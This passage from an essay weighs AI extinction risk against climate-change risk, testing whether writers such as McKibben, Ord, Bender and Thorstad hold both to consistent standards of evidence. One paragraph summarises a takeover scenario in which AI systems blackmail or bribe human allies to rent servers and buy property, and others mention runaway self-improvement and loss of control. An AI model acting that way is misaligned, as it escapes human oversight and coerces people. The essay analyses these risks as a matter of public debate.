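Bender's main objection, that a system trained only on text can't learn meaning, has no climate counterpart, so the swap test can't be applied to it. It does badly on the evidence test because no performance by such a system could count against it. The swap test is easier to apply to the claim that extinction is a "fantasy". In September 2025 Bender and Hanna devoted an episode of their podcast to how science-fiction writing had influenced "AI boosters". It probably has, but silly films about climate disasters don't make warming less real. Hanna also called p(doom) the wrong question. To be consistent, she and Bender would have to reject a made-up probability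 of climate collapse too, and they may be willing to.

The tests apply least to Klein, because she makes no claim about AI extinction and her case against data centres depends only on ordinary warming and a revived market for gas.

### Good reasons for treating the risks differently

People who put climate first often say that scientists have measured how warming causes harm but not how AI would cause extinction. That is a good reason to be more confident in climate forecasts and to spend more on them now, but the early history of climate politics shows that it is a poor reason to call AI risk imaginary.

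When James Hansen, a NASA scientist, warned the US Senate about warming in 1988, most of the harm was still a forecast. An essay in Asterisk argues that climate advocates originally treated uncertainty as the reason to take precautions, and only later based their case on present damage. One turning point was a 2012 workshop in La Jolla, California, where scientists and campaigners studied the fight against tobacco companies and decided they needed to show that warming was already hurting people. Myles Allen, a climatologist who attended, had complained that scientists talked about "the climate of the twenty-second century rather than what's happening now". Critics of AI safety make much the same complaint today.

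The essay is hostile to this change and sometimes unfair to it. It belittles a finding that warming made an Indian heatwave 30 times more likely, because the heatwave was only about one degree hotter than it would have been without warming. Both figures can be right, since a small shift in the average makes extremes far more common, and one degree matters a lot to someone working outdoors in heat near the limit of what the body can stand. But Asterisk is right that the evidence of present harm varies. It is much firmer for extreme heat and heavy rain than for floods, droughts and hurricanes.

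If senators had counted only measured damage, they would have been wrong to ignore James Hansen's 1988 warning about global warming. Hansen could draw on more than a century of physics research on the greenhouse effect and a long record of global temperatures that he and his colleagues had compiled. People who warn about AI don't have comparable evidence. A senator who trusted Hansen could therefore consistently want more evidence about AI before passing an expensive law, but not dismiss a danger as unreal just because it hasn't hurt anyone yet.

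Expert agreement is another good reason to treat the two risks differently. Climate scientists agree that people are causing the warming, while AI researchers are divided about extinction, so outsiders can rely on climate scientists with much more confidence. But anyone who defers to climate scientists should also defer to them on the risk of extinction from warming. In *I think most climate scientists do not predict human extinction from warming*, a discussion among effective altruists, one participant guesses that the typical expert would put that risk far below the figures longtermist philosophers give. Nothing in the IPCC's reports contradicts this guess.

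AI experts are divided over the danger, but the field hasn't dismissed it. Robinson took comfort from Timnit Gebru, who told him that he was right about superintelligence and that "what they're selling is bullshit". Gebru is an expert, but so is Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook. Robinson mentions Russell's book on losing control of AI in the same essay. Climate campaigners are rightly unimpressed when a climate sceptic cites a single physicist who agrees with them.

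Climate change also has a known remedy, which is to stop burning fossil fuels. That justifies spending on it first, since money achieves more where people know what to do. Geoffrey Hinton drew a different lesson. The headline of Daniel (2023), *The ‘godfather of A.I.’ says his technology is a bigger threat*, quotes him as saying of AI that "It's not at all clear what you should do". The two conclusions are compatible. A hospital may sensibly spend most of its budget on diseases it can treat, but an untreatable disease is just as real and is a better subject for research.

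A known remedy can still be hard to carry out. According to Asterisk, fossil fuels supplied about 90% of the world's primary energy in 1990 and still supply 87%. In surveys, people support climate policies in general but aren't willing to pay much for them.

Warming already harms poor people most, though they did least to cause it. This is a strong moral reason for putting climate first, and longtermists have given critics some cause to think they don't appreciate it. Torres cites a 2013 dissertation in which the philosopher Nick Beckstead argued that saving a life in a rich country matters substantially more than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal, because rich economies do more to shape the far future. A critic can reject that argument entirely. But extinction would kill the poor along with everyone else, and they have had the least say in whether anyone builds the AI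 that might cause it. Justice can be a reason to tackle one danger first, but it isn't evidence that the other doesn't exist.

### Worrying about both

Bill McKibben, who has campaigned on climate change since the 1980s, signed the CAIS statement. In an email to a reporter that PBS published, he explained that people had failed to heed the early warnings about warming 35 years before, so it would be smart to "think this one through before it's all a done deal".

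His 2003 book *Enough* had already warned about AI, robotics and human genetic engineering. He returned to the subject in an interview with Common Dreams (2019), where he called such technologies existential threats because they could mean "the end of what it means to be human". This is a fear about people losing their purpose, which could happen without anyone dying.

By the spring of 2023, McKibben was writing about extinction itself. *Regular Old Intelligence is Sufficient* called AI "the other possible apocalypse" and supported that March's call for a pause. He accepted that language models work like "giant auto-correction devices" that guess the next word, but they still frightened him. He saw no need to hurry, since the sun will last for billions of years. If ordinary scientists took a generation or two longer to work out the structure of every protein, some people would die for lack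 of a drug, but, he wrote, "erring on the side of avoiding extinction seems mathematically sound". He also thought AI wasn't needed to stop warming, because engineers had already made solar and wind power cheap.

McKibben passes the level test because he compares early warnings with early warnings. He also passes the swap test, having spent his career arguing against people who wanted to wait for proof. But he doesn't say what would reassure him about AI, and he chose a warning that came true as his precedent. He writes that warnings "generally come too early until they are too late", which doesn't account for warnings that were wrong, like Paul Ehrlich's forecast of mass famine.

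Someone can also hold both risks to the same standard by accepting claims about each too easily. Hansen talked McKibben out of a target of 450 parts per million of carbon dioxide, and McKibben made 350 the goal of the climate group he founded. Asterisk objects that nothing special happens at either level. McKibben also wrote that 10% of the people inventing AI think it might wipe out humanity. He was probably misreporting a survey in which the median researcher gave a 10% chance to an outcome that bad.

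### Ord's two numbers

The same tests apply to people who fear AI and rank climate change low. Their most-quoted figures come from Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*, which puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 1,000 from climate change and 1 in 10 from AI. Ord says each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. Even if his climate estimate is three times too low and his AI estimate three times too high, the risk from AI would still be about eleven times the risk from climate change.

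He passes the level test, since both numbers refer to existential catastrophe in the wide sense. Critics attack them from several directions:

- The climate figure may be too high. A participant in *I think most climate scientists do not predict human extinction from warming* thinks so, and criticises a study that predicts around six billion deaths from starvation at 8 to 12 °C of warming, because it assumes that farmers wouldn't use any new land. Even six billion deaths would leave survivors.
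- It may be too low. Models of the economy mostly leave out war and mass migration, so they can't show how likely either is to bring down a civilisation. Longtermists may also look at the wrong thresholds. A reader's comment under a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) article accuses William MacAskill of considering the heat that kills crops, at about 45 °C, when his own source was more concerned with the 30 to 34 °C that can ruin a harvest at flowering time.
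- The AI figure is a judgement with no track record behind it, as Narayanan and Kapoor would say of any such number.

The swap test raises a harder problem for Ord. He assigns a higher probability to catastrophe from AI than from climate change, though people understand the AI risk less and have had less chance to discover obstacles to it. Not knowing of any obstacles is a fair reason to worry, but a weak reason for an estimate as high as 1 in 10.

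Some of Ord's allies are less careful about what they compare. When 80,000 Hours says that 13 °C of warming probably wouldn't "directly" cause extinction, it excludes war and famine, although it gives a separate guess for indirect effects. Stories about AI takeover are usually allowed more indirect steps. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, describes a scenario at least as indirect as a drought that starts a war, in which AI systems recruit human allies through blackmail or promises and have them rent servers and buy property.

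Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a leading donor to AI safety, said in 2020 that climate change won't be an existential risk "unless there's a runaway scenario". Current Affairs' *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (2021) replied that runaway warming is unlikely but not impossible. Tallinn's condition is reasonable. But many arguments that AI could cause extinction also depend on a runaway scenario, in which a system improves itself faster than people can respond, and nobody has observed that either.

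Nick Bostrom wrote that growth would far outweigh the economic harm from warming, since world output rose by about 3,700% over the twentieth century. That may be right about the central forecast. But the argument would fail the level test as badly as anything the critics have written if someone used it to rank warming below AI extinction.

### Doubting both

David Thorstad is the sceptical counterpart to McKibben. A philosopher who worked at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, a centre of longtermist research, he thinks estimates of existential risk are often too high. He has written against the idea that AI will improve itself explosively, and a participant in *I think most climate scientists do not predict human extinction from warming* recalls him complaining that Ord's climate figure was far too high. If that recollection is right, he doubts both dangers and so passes the swap test.

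Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, also argues that high estimates tend to weaken the case for fighting existential risk. He extends a model that Ord helped to devise. In its simplest form, every century is equally valuable and has the same chance r of ending in catastrophe, so humanity can expect to survive for

(1 − r) ÷ r centuries

Ord puts the total risk this century at about 1 in 6. If the risk per century, r, stayed at that level, humanity could expect five more centuries. Removing all of this century's risk, but none of the later risk, would raise the expected number to 1 ÷ r, or six. If r were only 1 in 100, the same change would raise it from 99 to 100. The gain is one century in both cases because a higher risk in later centuries shortens the future that would be saved.

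Ord answers that humanity is in an unusually dangerous period and will be much safer afterwards, which would make surviving it enormously valuable. A longtermist who is very pessimistic about AI therefore has to be very optimistic about what follows, and needs evidence for both. This argument doesn't apply to somebody who fears AI because of the danger to people alive now. For them, a one in six chance of everyone dying this century is far worse than a one in a hundred chance, however long humanity might last if it survived.
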